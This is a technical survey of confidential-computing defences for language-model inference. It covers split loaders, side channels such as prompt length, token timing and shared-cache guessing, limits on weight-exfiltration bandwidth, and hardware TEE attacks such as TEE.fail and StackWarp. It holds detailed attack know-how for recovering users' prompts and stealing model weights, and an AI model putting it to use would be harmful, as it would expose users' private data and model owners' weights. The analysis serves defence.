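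Array sizes need similar care. If a request describes an array with 2³² rows and 2³² columns, the array has 2⁶⁴ elements, one more than the largest number that fits in 64 bits, so multiplying without an overflow check would give zero. The loader might then reserve no memory for an array that later operations treat as enormous. Rust normally prevents a program from writing past the end of an array in its own memory, but it can't enforce this for GPU memory, which the loader manages through NVIDIA's driver.

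The weights file is easier to protect than the framework's requests. The model owner can encrypt the file in a way that detects changes, so the loader can reject an altered file before interpreting its contents. The framework's requests have no such protection, because the attacker may be writing them.

GIFT also passes these requests through memory that the framework and the loader share. If the loader checked a request there and read it again when launching the kernel, the framework could change an address between the two steps. The usual defence is to copy the request into the loader's private memory, then check and use only the copy. Honeycomb deals with a related danger by putting kernels' code and arguments in memory that the kernels can't modify.

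The loader's network software can also be attacked. A loader that communicates with a keyserver needs code for encrypted connections and may need code to look up network addresses. An attacker who controls the host can pose as the server and send malformed replies to either. Encryption doesn't fully prevent this, because the two sides exchange their first messages before they have agreed on a key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also list open ports and unnecessary software as risks, and they name PyTorch and TensorFlow among the libraries whose flaws could endanger the TEE. Importing either library into the loader would bring back millions of lines of code that the split was meant to exclude.

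## What can still leak through permitted traffic

An attacker who controls the serving framework can learn about users without breaking the loader's rules, because the framework needs each request's length and finish time to manage it. Information that escapes through the size, timing or pattern of messages, instead of their contents, is said to leak through a side channel.

| What the framework can observe | Why it needs this | What it may reveal |
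|---|---|---|
| Length of the prompt | To reserve cache space | Which of several known documents the user sent |
| Arrival time of each token | To schedule the next pass | The topic, or how predictable the text is |
| End of the answer | To free memory | The answer itself, if only a few answers are possible |
| Reuse of a user's cache blocks | To avoid processing the same opening twice | That a request continues an earlier conversation |
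| Users who share a cached opening | To avoid repeating that work for each user | That they use the same application or document |

An internet provider can also record the size and timing of encrypted messages, and any customer can time the answers to their own requests.

Length alone can reveal a lot about a prompt. In *OTRO*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 20,000 prompts from ChatGPT conversations and calculated how much an attacker who had the whole list would learn from a prompt's length in bytes. A prompt chosen at random from the list has an uncertainty of log₂(20,000), or 14.29 bits. Knowing the length removed 8.75 bits on average, leaving 5.54 bits, which is equivalent to about 47 equally likely prompts. For prompts over 500 bytes, the equivalent was only about two. Attackers rarely have a list that contains the exact prompt, so these figures exaggerate the danger for free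 text. They are more realistic for an attacker who wants to know which of several known contracts a user uploaded. GIFT reveals the number of tokens instead of bytes, which is less precise because one token often covers several characters.

### Why identical tokens need different ciphertexts

GIFT encrypts tokens with a block cipher, which turns a fixed-size block into ciphertext and always gives the same result for the same block and key. If GIFT encrypted token numbers alone, the ciphertext would reveal every repetition in a user's text to the framework. With one token per word, "the cat and the dog and the bird" would have the pattern A B C A D C A E. An attacker could guess that the most frequent ciphertext stands for "the" and work out other common words in the same way.

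Known text would make the encrypted tokens much easier to identify. Many applications start every prompt with the same instructions. An attacker who had those instructions could match each ciphertext to its token and then recognise the same tokens throughout the user's private text.

Shi and colleagues prevent this by having GIFT add 64 random bits to each 64-bit token number. The loader discards these bits after decryption. A ciphertext could repeat by chance only if the same token received the same random value twice. If a user sent one token a million times under one key, the chance of any repetition would be about 1 in 37 million.

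A stream cipher, which encrypts a whole sequence at once, could also hide repetition, but it would make it harder for the framework to split prompts or append tokens. The random values increase the size of each token from 8 to 16 bytes, but token encryption still takes less than 1% of the time needed to serve a request.

### Why the framework must know when an answer ends

A model finishes its answer by producing an end token. If the loader encrypted this token like any other, the framework couldn't recognise it and would keep running the request up to the maximum length. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, a 200-token answer would need about 20 times as many passes and would occupy cache memory throughout. GIFT avoids this by using a special ciphertext for the end token, but this reveals the exact length of the answer.

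Response length matters most when an application gives only a few possible answers. If a clinic's system replies either "benign" or "needs urgent referral to a specialist", the length reveals the result. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) cites earlier research in which the number of output tokens revealed the target language of a translation or the category a model had assigned to a text.

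A loader could hide an answer's exact length by signaling the end only at the next multiple of 64 tokens. A 200-token answer would then appear to have 256 tokens and would require 28% more passes. Shi and colleagues don't describe such padding in GIFT.

### Recognising a topic from encrypted traffic

Chat services usually send an answer piece by piece as the model produces it. McDonald and Bar Or tested whether someone who could see only the encrypted traffic could recognise the topic of a conversation. They chose the legality of money laundering as the topic and had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercially available models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted messages, holding back a fifth of the money-laundering questions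 for testing.

For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored over 98% on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic) and recall (the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags). McDonald and Bar Or also projected the results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. They estimated that, for 17 models, an observer could find 5–20% of the conversations on the topic with no false alarms.

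The experiment is too small to support the claim of no false alarms. Even if a classifier had wrongly flagged none of the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1 in 3,900, at 95% confidence. With 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic, that rate would produce two or three false alarms per conversation on the topic, and the classifier would find at most a fifth of the conversations it was looking for. The experiment is good evidence that traffic patterns reveal a topic, but it doesn't establish that an observer could reliably pick out rare conversations.

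GIFT would hide the length of each token but not its timing. Ordinary encryption preserves the length of the text, so a message with a long word is larger than one with a short word. GIFT's tokens all take up 16 bytes, so the size of a message reveals only how many tokens it contains. For one model, GPT-4.1 nano on Microsoft's service, timing alone gave a score of 84.0%, compared with 91.0% for size alone. An attacker inside the framework would probably get more accurate timings than a network observer, because network delays wouldn't distort them.

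Speculative decoding makes the timing more informative. When the text is predictable, the main model accepts more of the guessed tokens, so each pass adds more tokens to the answer. McDonald and Bar Or describe an earlier attack by Carlini and Nasr that used these timing variations to infer properties of encrypted conversations.

McDonald and Bar Or tried three defences: adding random padding, sending tokens in groups, and inserting extra packets. Each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely. The loader would have to apply these defences itself to protect against a compromised framework as well, because the framework handles the tokens before they reach the network.

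### Guessing prompts through a shared cache

Cache sharing lets an ordinary customer test guesses about other people's prompts. If an earlier prompt began with the same words, the framework can reuse that prompt's cache blocks, and the first token of the answer arrives sooner. Suppose Alice has asked for a letter to a tenant at a particular address. Bob can send the same request with different addresses and time the responses. An unusually fast response suggests he has found Alice's address.

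Bob needs predictable text for this. vLLM's default blocks contain 16 tokens, so he has to guess every token in a block correctly before he sees any difference. With one unknown word and 1,000 plausible choices, he needs at most 1,000 attempts. With three such words in the same block, he might need a billion.

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports that three attacks, PromptPeek, EarlyBird and InputSnatch, reconstruct prompts with a 100% success rate. The paper, which proposes a defence, takes that figure from other researchers' experiments, and it is unlikely to hold for arbitrary text. The paper attributes all three attacks to the cache identifying a block by its tokens alone, regardless of who sent them. The proposed defence adds a secret value tied to each user, so that identical text from two users no longer matches.

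*Mirage* (2026) points out that giving each user a separate cache eliminates timing leaks between users but loses the benefit of shared openings. For example, if 50 users of an application all start with the same 1,000 tokens of instructions, a shared cache needs only one copy, which takes 400 MB at the 400 KB per token of the OPT model mentioned earlier. Separate caches need 20 GB in total. *Governing the KV Cache* also proposes a refinement meant to preserve some reuse between users.

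GIFT's ownership rules already keep users' caches apart, but the framework can still see when a device resends earlier ciphertext to continue a conversation.

In Anthropic's design, the API server has the plaintext and could signal to the framework which prompts begin alike. Anthropic doesn't say whether the server does this. If it used ordinary hashes, an attacker in the framework could hash guesses at a prompt's opening and compare them with the server's hashes, without timing anything. Hashing with a secret key would prevent that, though the attacker could still see which users' prompts began alike.

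### Hiding the memory addresses a tokenizer reads

Memory encryption conceals the values a program reads but not the addresses it reads them from. This can expose prompts when a service tokenizes them inside a TEE on the server. To tokenize a word, the program looks up its characters in one table, then looks up neighbouring pairs in another to decide which to join, so the sequence of addresses depends on the text. An attacker who controls the hypervisor and has worked out where each entry is stored can retrace the lookups to reconstruct the prompt. Lee and colleagues describe an attack, TDXRay, that reconstructed prompts from a confidential virtual machine with over 90% similarity to the originals.

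Their defence, OTRO, stores the tables in a secret random order, so an address no longer reveals which entry the program read. The order has to change after a certain number of lookups, and reshuffling is slow. Because the tables' contents never change while the model is running, OTRO can keep several shuffled copies and reshuffle the used ones in the background. It also tokenizes the next part of a long prompt while the GPU processes the previous part.

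How much OTRO slows responses depends on the length of the prompt. For three of the four models tested, the wait for the first token with 2,000-word prompts was 1.8 to 2.1 times as long as on the unprotected system. With 100,000-word prompts, OTRO was 2–4% faster. That gain comes from overlapping the CPU's and GPU's work, which could presumably speed up an unprotected tokenizer too. The fourth model, Gemma-3-4B, processed prompts too quickly to hide the time spent reshuffling, and its wait was still 1.4 to 1.9 times as long with prompts over 16,000 words. In a load test with Llama-3.1-8B, maximum throughput fell by no more than 2%. The protected tables needed 1.2 to 2.4 GB of extra memory.

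GIFT avoids this leak by tokenizing on the user's device. OTRO is more relevant to a service that must process text on the server, but it leaves the prompt's length visible.

### How quickly stolen weights could leave

Weights never need to leave the loader, but answers do, and an attacker who had found a flaw in the loader could try to send weights out in their place. The capacity of the outbound connection then sets a minimum time for the theft:

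time = size of the weights ÷ outbound rate

For a model of 1 terabyte (10¹² bytes), the difference between a fast connection and one sized for answers is large:

| Outbound limit | Bytes per second | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 125 million | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 10,000 tokens per second, 16 bytes each | 160,000 | 72 days |

Anthropic suggests that more capable models may justify an additional limit on outbound bandwidth for servers that hold unencrypted weights. It lists the limit as a possible future safeguard at the loader but does not specify a maximum rate.

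A limit inside the loader could slow an attacker who controls the framework and misuses permitted kernels, but an attacker who had taken over the loader could switch it off, so separate hardware or software should enforce a limit too. The operator also has to limit the total across all its servers. If an attacker took different parts of the model from 20 machines at once, the 72 days would shrink to less than four.

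A tight limit is hard to maintain when prefill and decode run on different machines, because the KV cache has to travel between them. At 400 KB per token, the cache is 25,000 times as large as the encrypted token. A limit high enough for the cache would hardly slow a thief, so an operator would need a separate, closely controlled connection for this traffic.

Compression also weakens the limit. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate that thieves could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality, which would cut the 72 days to between 17 hours and four and a half days. The higher compression factors are less certain, since their main test of 16-fold compression used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

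A bandwidth limit therefore gives the operator more time to detect a theft. If, for illustration, monitoring had a 5% chance of detecting the theft each day, a thief would have about a 2% chance of going undetected for 72 days, compared with 79% for four and a half days. A thief can also hide stolen data in answers that look normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking answers against the model's expected output, which limits how much hidden data they can carry.

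### What the designs exclude from their guarantees

Shi and colleagues place side channels outside GIFT's threat model and leave them to other defences. In their white paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic list hardware side channels among the risks inherent in confidential computing, and note that a system's threat model may exclude some of them. They don't discuss message lengths or response times.

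Anthropic's post says that a correctly running loader meets its confidentiality requirements "no matter what the rest of the system does". That can be true of the contents of prompts and answers, but not of their lengths and timing, which the rest of the system has to handle.

Cohere's encrypted inference service runs the whole inference server in a TEE. Its *Security Model* lists remaining risks that include side-channel attacks on the hardware and the observation of timing, message sizes and which model a customer uses.

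## What must be trusted beneath the loader

Even a flawless loader can leak plaintext if something beneath it fails. The operating system in its virtual machine can read its memory, and the accelerator's driver and runtime library help move data to the chip. Firmware, the software built into hardware, works with the chips to set up the isolation, and it also signs the attestation. In some designs, the guarantee also depends on the hypervisor and on everyone who can open the server.

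### Counting the code in GIFT-CC

Shi and colleagues tally the trusted code in GIFT-CC, the version of GIFT that runs in a TEE. The loader's confidential virtual machine contains a cut-down Linux of about 1 million lines, a CUDA driver of 1.4 million lines, and the CUDA runtime, the library that programs call to use the GPU. The runtime's size is unknown because NVIDIA keeps its source code closed.

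To see what the split contributes, compare GIFT-CC with a confidential virtual machine that runs all of vLLM on the same Linux and the same driver:

| Software inside the confidential virtual machine | All of vLLM inside | GIFT-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal Linux | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| CUDA driver | 1,400,000 | 1,400,000 |
| CUDA runtime | Unknown | Unknown |
| vLLM and its dependencies | 3,600,000 | 0 |
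| Loader | 0 | 5,600 |
| Total that can be counted | 6.0 million | 2.4 million |

The split removes about 60% of the countable lines. Comparing vLLM with the loader alone would give a reduction of over 99%, but the loader can't run without the other 2.4 million lines. The true reduction is below 60%, because the count omits the runtime, which belongs in the totals both before and after the split. If the runtime had 1 million lines, the reduction would be 51%, and with 3 million it would be 40%.

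Shi and colleagues also credit GIFT-CC with excluding the host's full Linux and other cloud software, which they estimate at over 30 million lines. But the confidential virtual machine is what excludes that code, and it would do so even if all of vLLM ran inside it. The split accounts for only 11% of the 33.6 million lines that GIFT-CC leaves out.

The basic version of GIFT has no TEE and depends on the hypervisor to isolate the loader. The prototype uses KVM, which is part of Linux, and this puts much of the host's operating system back in the TCB. Shi and colleagues suggest replacing KVM with one of several smaller hypervisors that researchers have built for security.

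They argue that the remaining code is fairly safe because a compromised framework can reach it only through the loader's 32 interfaces. This is a good argument against an attacker in the framework, but GIFT-CC also has to withstand one who controls the hypervisor. The argument is weaker there because the hypervisor schedules the virtual machine and delivers its interrupts. The attacks CacheWarp, WeSee and Heckler, for example, would not need the loader's interfaces. All three exploited the connection between a confidential virtual machine and its hypervisor, according to *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026), a post on the security practitioner's blog Unmitigated Risk.

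### CUDA's record of vulnerabilities

Shi and colleagues also defend the remaining code by saying that CUDA has had no public CVEs in the past decade. Their only source is CVEdetails.com, a third-party catalogue. NVIDIA's own security bulletins contradict the claim unless "CUDA" has a very narrow meaning.

The bulletins list CVEs in the CUDA Toolkit, including several from early 2025 in command-line tools that inspect compiled programs. A loader wouldn't need those tools. The GPU driver is more relevant, and NVIDIA regularly publishes flaws in it under the name "GPU Display Driver", so a search for "CUDA" could miss them. For example, CVE-2024-0090 let a user make the Windows and Linux driver write outside its allotted memory.

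Many driver flaws are exploitable only by someone who can already run programs on the machine. In GIFT-CC, an outsider would first have to get past the loader, so a driver flaw is less dangerous there than on a shared server. But 1.4 million lines of driver code probably contain serious flaws. Mai and colleagues found five security bugs in AMD's driver while building Honeycomb.

### Firmware that outsiders can't inspect

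The tally leaves out firmware. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed how NVIDIA's confidential mode works on the H100 GPU. They had to infer much of this by intercepting messages between the driver and the chip and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents, because most of the relevant software is closed.

They describe three small processors inside the GPU that support the confidential mode:

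- The Foundation Security Processor checks NVIDIA's signatures on firmware before that firmware starts.
- The GPU System Processor manages the chip and agrees on a secret with the driver, from which both derive the keys that protect their traffic.
- The Secure Processor decrypts incoming data and appears to produce the GPU's attestation, using keys derived from one that NVIDIA burns into each chip.

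Outsiders can't confirm even this division of labour. An NVIDIA talk assigned attestation to the Foundation Security Processor, while its patents assign it to the Secure Processor. Gu and colleagues note that the difference doesn't affect security, since both processors are trusted. But an auditor who could read all of GIFT's loader would still have to take NVIDIA's word for the firmware.

Gu and colleagues also found that data moves between the processor and the GPU along several paths, each with its own format and protection. NVIDIA kept the older paths so that existing programs would run unchanged, which enlarged the attack surface. The researchers tested whether data stayed protected on these paths and reported their security findings to NVIDIA. They tested one H100 at a time because the confidential mode on their server didn't support several GPUs together.

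Chip makers could also ship a flaw that someone else planted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker might alter a vendor's source code or replace hardware on its way to the data centre. They cite RAND's recommendation that organisations at SL5 employ experts to search for unknown flaws in every component that helps protect the weights. Closed firmware makes that search much harder.

### Ways to attach an accelerator

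How much must be trusted also depends on where the data is decrypted and how it reaches the accelerator. The accelerator can decrypt the data itself, a TEE on the processor can pass it to a TEE on the accelerator, or a protected program on the processor can control an accelerator that has no confidential-computing features.

ASCEND-CC is an example of an accelerator that decrypts for itself. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *ASCEND-CC*, modified the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, a data-centre chip for neural networks, so that the host computer needs no TEE at all. The system works as follows:

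1. The model owner and the user each agree on a key with the chip, which has an identity key from the factory.
2. The untrusted host copies the encrypted model and the encrypted prompt into the chip's memory.
3. The chip cuts off the host's access to that memory.
4. The chip checks that the model's programs are the approved ones and in the right order, then decrypts the data.
5. The chip runs the model, encrypts the result with the user's key, and only then lets the host copy it.

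The chip must cut off the host's access before it decrypts, or the host could copy the plaintext. Checking the programs prevents the host from inserting an extra command that copies weights into the result.

Dhar and colleagues describe ASCEND-CC's TCB as "only the NPU itself" (neural processing unit). This excludes the host's processor, operating system and accelerator driver, but what remains isn't necessarily small. The NPU has its own control processor, which boots a minimal Linux, and firmware that schedules work and manages memory. Without a line count for this software, we can't tell whether ASCEND-CC has less trusted code than GIFT-CC.

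Dhar and colleagues also assume that the cloud provider runs the certificate system that model owners and users rely on to recognise a genuine chip. This assumption fits poorly with an untrusted provider, who could vouch for a fake chip. Huawei's signature on the chip's keys should prevent this if users check the signature themselves.

ASCEND-CC is also harder to use for a large public service. It serves one customer at a time, so it doesn't address vLLM's batching of requests from many users. The chip has 32 GB of memory, which is too little for a model with 70 billion parameters. Even a 13-billion-parameter model ran out of memory on inputs longer than about 2,000 tokens. Larger models would need several chips with protected links between them. ASCEND-CC added less than 1% to the time per pass for the two models that the paper singles out. The paper's security analysis is informal and excludes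 side channels.

NVIDIA's confidential mode requires two TEEs, one on the CPU and one on the GPU. The CPU's TEE holds the loader, which decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the GPU. Gu and colleagues stress that the confidential virtual machine can fully configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection. The guarantee therefore depends on two chip makers, such as Intel and NVIDIA, and on the virtual machine's operating system.

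GPU protection differs by generation. On the Hopper-generation H100, NVIDIA encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100's memory and its direct links to other GPUs (NVLink) remain unencrypted, so when a model is spread over several H100s, data passing between them must go through the host to stay protected. The paper reports that the newer Blackwell-generation B100 encrypts both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also describes encrypted NVLink, on a system that pairs the GPUs with Intel's TDX and lets a remote party check attestations from both the processor and the GPU.

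Shi and colleagues write that NVIDIA's confidential mode also protects NVLink, but they did not test this, because they ran GIFT-CC on a single H100. The H100's memory is unencrypted, but it is inside the same package as the GPU, so an attacker would have to open the package to reach it and would probably destroy the chip. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks.

The remaining option is a bridge to an accelerator without confidential features. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two versions. In one, hardware allows only the TEE to reach the accelerator, for example by reserving certain processor cores. In the other, the whole virtual machine counts as the TEE and the accelerator belongs to it, which is simpler but adds an operating system to the TCB. Both versions send data to the accelerator unencrypted. The operator must turn off the accelerator's debugging and performance counters,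 or someone could use them to read its memory.

| Way of attaching the accelerator | Example | What the guarantee rests on | Data between processor and accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator decrypts for itself | ASCEND-CC | The accelerator, its firmware and its maker | Encrypted |
| Paired TEEs | GIFT-CC on an H100 | Both chips, their firmware and makers, the guest operating system, the driver and the runtime | Encrypted |
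| Bridge | Anthropic's 2025 design | Both chips, the guest's software, the hypervisor and people with physical access | Unencrypted |

A self-decrypting accelerator requires trusting the fewest components, but only its maker can normally build one. Paired TEEs are the best option an operator can buy today, but they require trusting millions of lines of guest software. A bridge works with the widest range of chips but requires the most trust in the provider.

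### Why Anthropic's design relies on compute providers

In June 2025, Anthropic could get two of a TEE's features, disabled debugging and proof of which code is running, from widely available TPM-based technology. Encrypted memory was harder to get because methods for sharing it with an accelerator were not yet well established.

An accelerator reads the host's memory directly, but a confidential virtual machine blocks outside devices from its private memory. Software therefore encrypts the data and places it in a shared area. A network card can pass on the ciphertext without reading it. An accelerator has to compute on the data, so it needs a key and a protected way to use it, and accelerators without confidential features have neither.

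Without hardware-encrypted memory, the hypervisor or someone who tapped the memory inside the server could read the loader's plaintext. Anthropic wrote that it would keep working on this gap and meanwhile rely on its compute providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor. Anthropic also claims that the loader protects confidentiality whatever the rest of the system does, but this gap means the claim covers only the serving framework, not the provider.

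Providers can limit their own access to customers' data. The white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic points to the Nitro System of Amazon Web Services, which Amazon designed to prevent its operators from accessing that data. Amazon includes this guarantee in its service terms, and the security company NCC Group reviewed it in 2023. The white paper acknowledges that outsiders can find such controls difficult to verify. Operators who can't read a virtual machine can typically still use administrative tools to shut it down, copy it or change its security settings.

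### The dispute over insiders at compute providers

After the white paper appeared, critics publicly challenged this reliance, arguing that Anthropic was breaking its own safety policy. They read the policy's security standard as requiring protection against theft by sophisticated corporate attackers, a category they said included the compute providers that held Claude's weights. A senior executive at a provider could direct someone to alter a server and copy the weights from its memory. The critics took the white paper's list of necessary protections as an implicit admission that providers did not yet have them.

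A defender replied that the critics had shown only that Anthropic trusted its providers, which is normal in cloud computing. Companies compensate with guards, audits, monitoring and restricted access, and the critics hadn't identified which of these would fail. The defender believed that the weights ran inside a locked-down TEE and received keys only when needed. Some providers host top-secret data for the US government, which suggests that they know how to control insiders. The defender added that a design that formally removed trust in the provider wouldn't settle whether the weights were safe, since large cloud companies employ former state hackers who are used to attacking such systems.

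The critics answered that their complaint was about a broken commitment, not whether the defences were reasonable. They also doubted that the government comparison applied, because as far as they knew Claude ran in ordinary data centres as well as top-secret ones.

The critics' technical argument is stronger. According to Anthropic's own post, the company depended on the provider's hypervisor and physical security, which contradicts the idea that a TEE already kept the provider out. But this doesn't show that an executive could take the weights unnoticed. A theft would probably require several employees to cooperate, and it would put the provider's whole cloud business at risk. Whether the providers' controls would stop it depends on details that neither side had. Relying on the provider is reasonable against outside attackers, who would first have to defeat its security, but it offers little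 assurance against the provider itself.

### Physical attacks on memory encryption

Research published since then suggests that a TEE wouldn't have settled the dispute either. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on servers with DDR5, the current standard for server memory. The attacker records memory traffic with a device placed between the processor and the memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the device costs under $1,000 and uses off-the-shelf parts. The attacker also needs control of the server's software.

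TEE.fail exploits the processor's memory encryption, which adds no random bits to the data. The same value written to the same address always encrypts the same way, so an attacker who records enough traffic can recognise repeated values and use them to work out secret keys. GIFT avoids this weakness by adding random bits to each token.

The researchers extracted keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the current version of SEV. These included attestation-signing keys from fully updated machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the extraction takes about 15 minutes and that the researchers forged a TDX attestation with meaningless measurements, which passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

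A stolen attestation key is more dangerous than a single tapped server. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to sign a false statement that the approved loader is running. A keyserver that checked only the signature and the measurements would then send the attacker the key that decrypts the weights. Physical security at the real data centre would not prevent this. GPUs have the same problem because NVIDIA's confidential mode depends on the CPU's TEE. Researchers have used extracted keys to run AI workloads with no TEE protection while still passing NVIDIA's attestation.

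Battering RAM, which other researchers published a few weeks before TEE.fail, used a device costing about $50 to redirect memory accesses on the older DDR4 memory. This exposed data protected by Intel's SGX and defeated attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP.

Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail by saying that such physical attacks are outside their threat models. Intel assigned no CVE, and an update to microcode (the processor's internal code) couldn't fix the processor's memory encryption. AMD planned no firmware updates. Their position is consistent with their documentation, but it leaves customers who bought confidential computing to protect themselves from the cloud provider without protection against these attacks. Rezabek et al. (2026) observe that cloud TEEs already implicitly rely on the data-centre operator not to attack the hardware.

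A keyserver can reduce the danger by accepting only particular machines in known data centres. Ordinary attestation isn't enough for this. Flashbots, a company that uses TEEs for cryptocurrency trading, points out that an attestation identifies the code but not where it runs. Some providers issue certificates that fill this gap. Google, for example, signs certificates for the virtual TPMs in its cloud. Rezabek et al. consider such certificates adequate for customers who have a contract with the provider, but the certificates don't work across clouds or for customers who rent whole physical machines. They also can't stop data centre staff from tampering with an approved server.

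### Attacks that need no physical access

Other recent attacks need only control of the host's software, which confidential computing is explicitly meant to withstand.

| Attack | Published | Access the attacker needs | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | A device on the memory connection | SGX memory and SEV-SNP attestation |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | A device on the memory connection and control of the host's software | Secret keys, including those that sign attestations |
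| StackWarp | January 2026 | Control of the host's software | Control over how a program runs inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine |
| TDXRay | 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | Prompts that a program tokenizes inside a TDX virtual machine |
| Extraction of an SGX root key | March 2026 | The ability to run altered microcode on the chip | A permanent key in an Intel Gemini Lake processor |

StackWarp is probably the most serious of these for a loader. According to Unmitigated Risk, it affects AMD processors from the first Zen generation to the fifth. It lets the host alter the stack pointer, which a program uses to track where to continue. This might let an attacker make the loader skip a check, even if the loader's source code had no errors. AMD treats StackWarp, unlike TEE.fail, as a vulnerability with its own CVE. Gu and colleagues note that flaws in processor TEEs generally require prompt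 firmware or microcode updates, so a keyserver has to refuse machines that lack them.

The extracted root key is less of a direct threat because Gemini Lake processors are low-cost chips for PCs, not servers. But the key is in the chip's fuses, so no update can replace it.

Unmitigated Risk argues that these failures are structural. Intel designed SGX for single-user desktops, and even newer cloud TEEs share caches and other parts of the processor with software that may be hostile. The blog still supports confidential computing and cites Signal and Apple as companies that use it well.

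A TEE is still useful for a loader despite the attacks. An intruder who takes over the hypervisor remotely can read an ordinary virtual machine's memory directly, but needs an unpatched flaw or a side channel to get plaintext from a confidential virtual machine. A TEE-based loader has much less advantage over Anthropic's 2025 design against someone who can open the server, because both designs then depend on the data centre's physical security.

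## The alternative of trusting the whole serving stack

A confidential virtual machine can hold a complete serving framework as easily as a small loader, and many confidential AI services run their whole framework inside one. The framework processes plaintext there, as it would on an ordinary server. Developers don't have to split the software or write rules for kernels, but a flaw anywhere in the framework can expose users' data.

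### What runs inside the boundary

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for the user's own device. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original 2024 version, which runs on servers with Apple's own chips. Each server runs a cut-down version of the iPhone and Mac operating systems, along with inference software that Apple built for the purpose. The user's device encrypts each request for a small set of servers, so the load balancers that route it can't read it.

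Apple announced in June 2026 that it would also run PCC in Google's data centres, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). This version uses Intel's TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* counts every component, from the firmware to the application code, as part of the TCB. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

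Model Vault Encrypted is a commercial service from Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses. It runs the inference server in a confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. Each customer has dedicated machines, and the customer's software encrypts requests with keys that the TEE generates.

OpenPcc, the research system described earlier, keeps vLLM and the private key that decrypts users' requests in the same TDX virtual machine.

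NVIDIA's reference architecture lets one company run another's proprietary model. The model provider supplies encrypted weights and a guest image, which contains all the software for the virtual machine. A platform operator starts the image, and a key-release service checks its attestation before sending it the key to the weights. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the serving software in the image can be vLLM, Triton, one of NVIDIA's own products or a custom server. NVIDIA also describes a version for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines.

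### What outsiders can check

The designs differ in who checks the attestation and in how much anyone can learn about the approved software.

| Design | Who checks the attestation | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| PCC | The user's device | Software images, a public log of releases and part of the source code |
| Model Vault Encrypted | The customer's software | Source code of the container images and the build process, but not all firmware |
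| OpenPcc | The user's software | Source code of the prototype |
| NVIDIA's reference architecture | The key-release service | Whatever the parties agree to share |

A device sends data to PCC only if the server's measurements match an entry in the public log. Apple can't remove an entry without detection, so it can't later hide which software it approved. Apple also supplies tools for running a version of the software on a Mac. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an outside researcher used these tools to find a flaw in PCC's trusted start-up code. Apple fixed the flaw.

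Cohere relies on open-source images and reproducible builds, and asks its customers to trust Intel's attestation service. It acknowledges that some firmware and virtual devices from the hardware vendor and cloud platform are closed-source. Attestation can identify their versions, but customers can't inspect the code.

In a comparison of seven confidential inference systems, *OpenPcc* gives its own system full marks for reproducible builds and user anonymity, but those marks describe the intended design, not the prototype. According to the paper's section on future work, the prototype starts from an ordinary Debian Linux image without a reproducible build. The prototype also lacks the privacy relay that would hide users' internet addresses.

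NVIDIA's architecture doesn't require either party to disclose its source code. NVIDIA expects the parties to agree on signed software, permitted network connections, logging rules and the policy for releasing keys. It suggests source review or an outside audit for high-assurance deployments. Without either, a customer can confirm that the agreed image is running but may not know what the image does with prompts. NVIDIA's threat model excludes a malicious guest image from the model provider.

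*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* concludes that no private AI cloud is fully verifiable to users today. Even with PCC, which goes further than most, outsiders have to analyse much of the software without its source code.

### One bug in two designs

Suppose the serving framework has a bug that lets a malformed request run its sender's code (remote code execution). An attacker who is an ordinary customer sends such a request to a service that trusts its whole serving stack.

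1. The attacker's device checks the attestation, encrypts the request and sends it. The TEE decrypts it and passes it to the framework.
2. The malformed request triggers the bug. The attacker's code now runs inside the framework, which holds the tokens of every user it is serving.
3. The code can read those tokens and copy other users' cache data from the GPU. It may also be able to copy the weights.
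4. The attacker's code puts the stolen data in the answer to the attacker's own request. The TEE encrypts this answer and sends it out like any other.

The hardware works correctly throughout. The attestation remains valid after the break-in, so other users' devices keep sending prompts.

With a loader, the same bug gives the attacker control of a framework that holds only ciphertext. The attacker can still ask the loader to run kernels on other users' data. GIFT's ownership rules should block such launches, but Anthropic's virtual accelerator is less certain to block them.

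| Attacker's aim | Whole stack in the TEE | Loader with ownership checks |
|---|---|---|
| Read current prompts | Succeeds | Gets ciphertext |
| Copy another user's cache data | Succeeds | The loader refuses |
| Copy the weights | Probably succeeds | Depends on which results the loader releases |
| Take the key that decrypts requests | Succeeds if the framework can read it | Needs a second flaw, in the loader |
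| Observe lengths and timing | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Alter or block answers | Succeeds | Succeeds |

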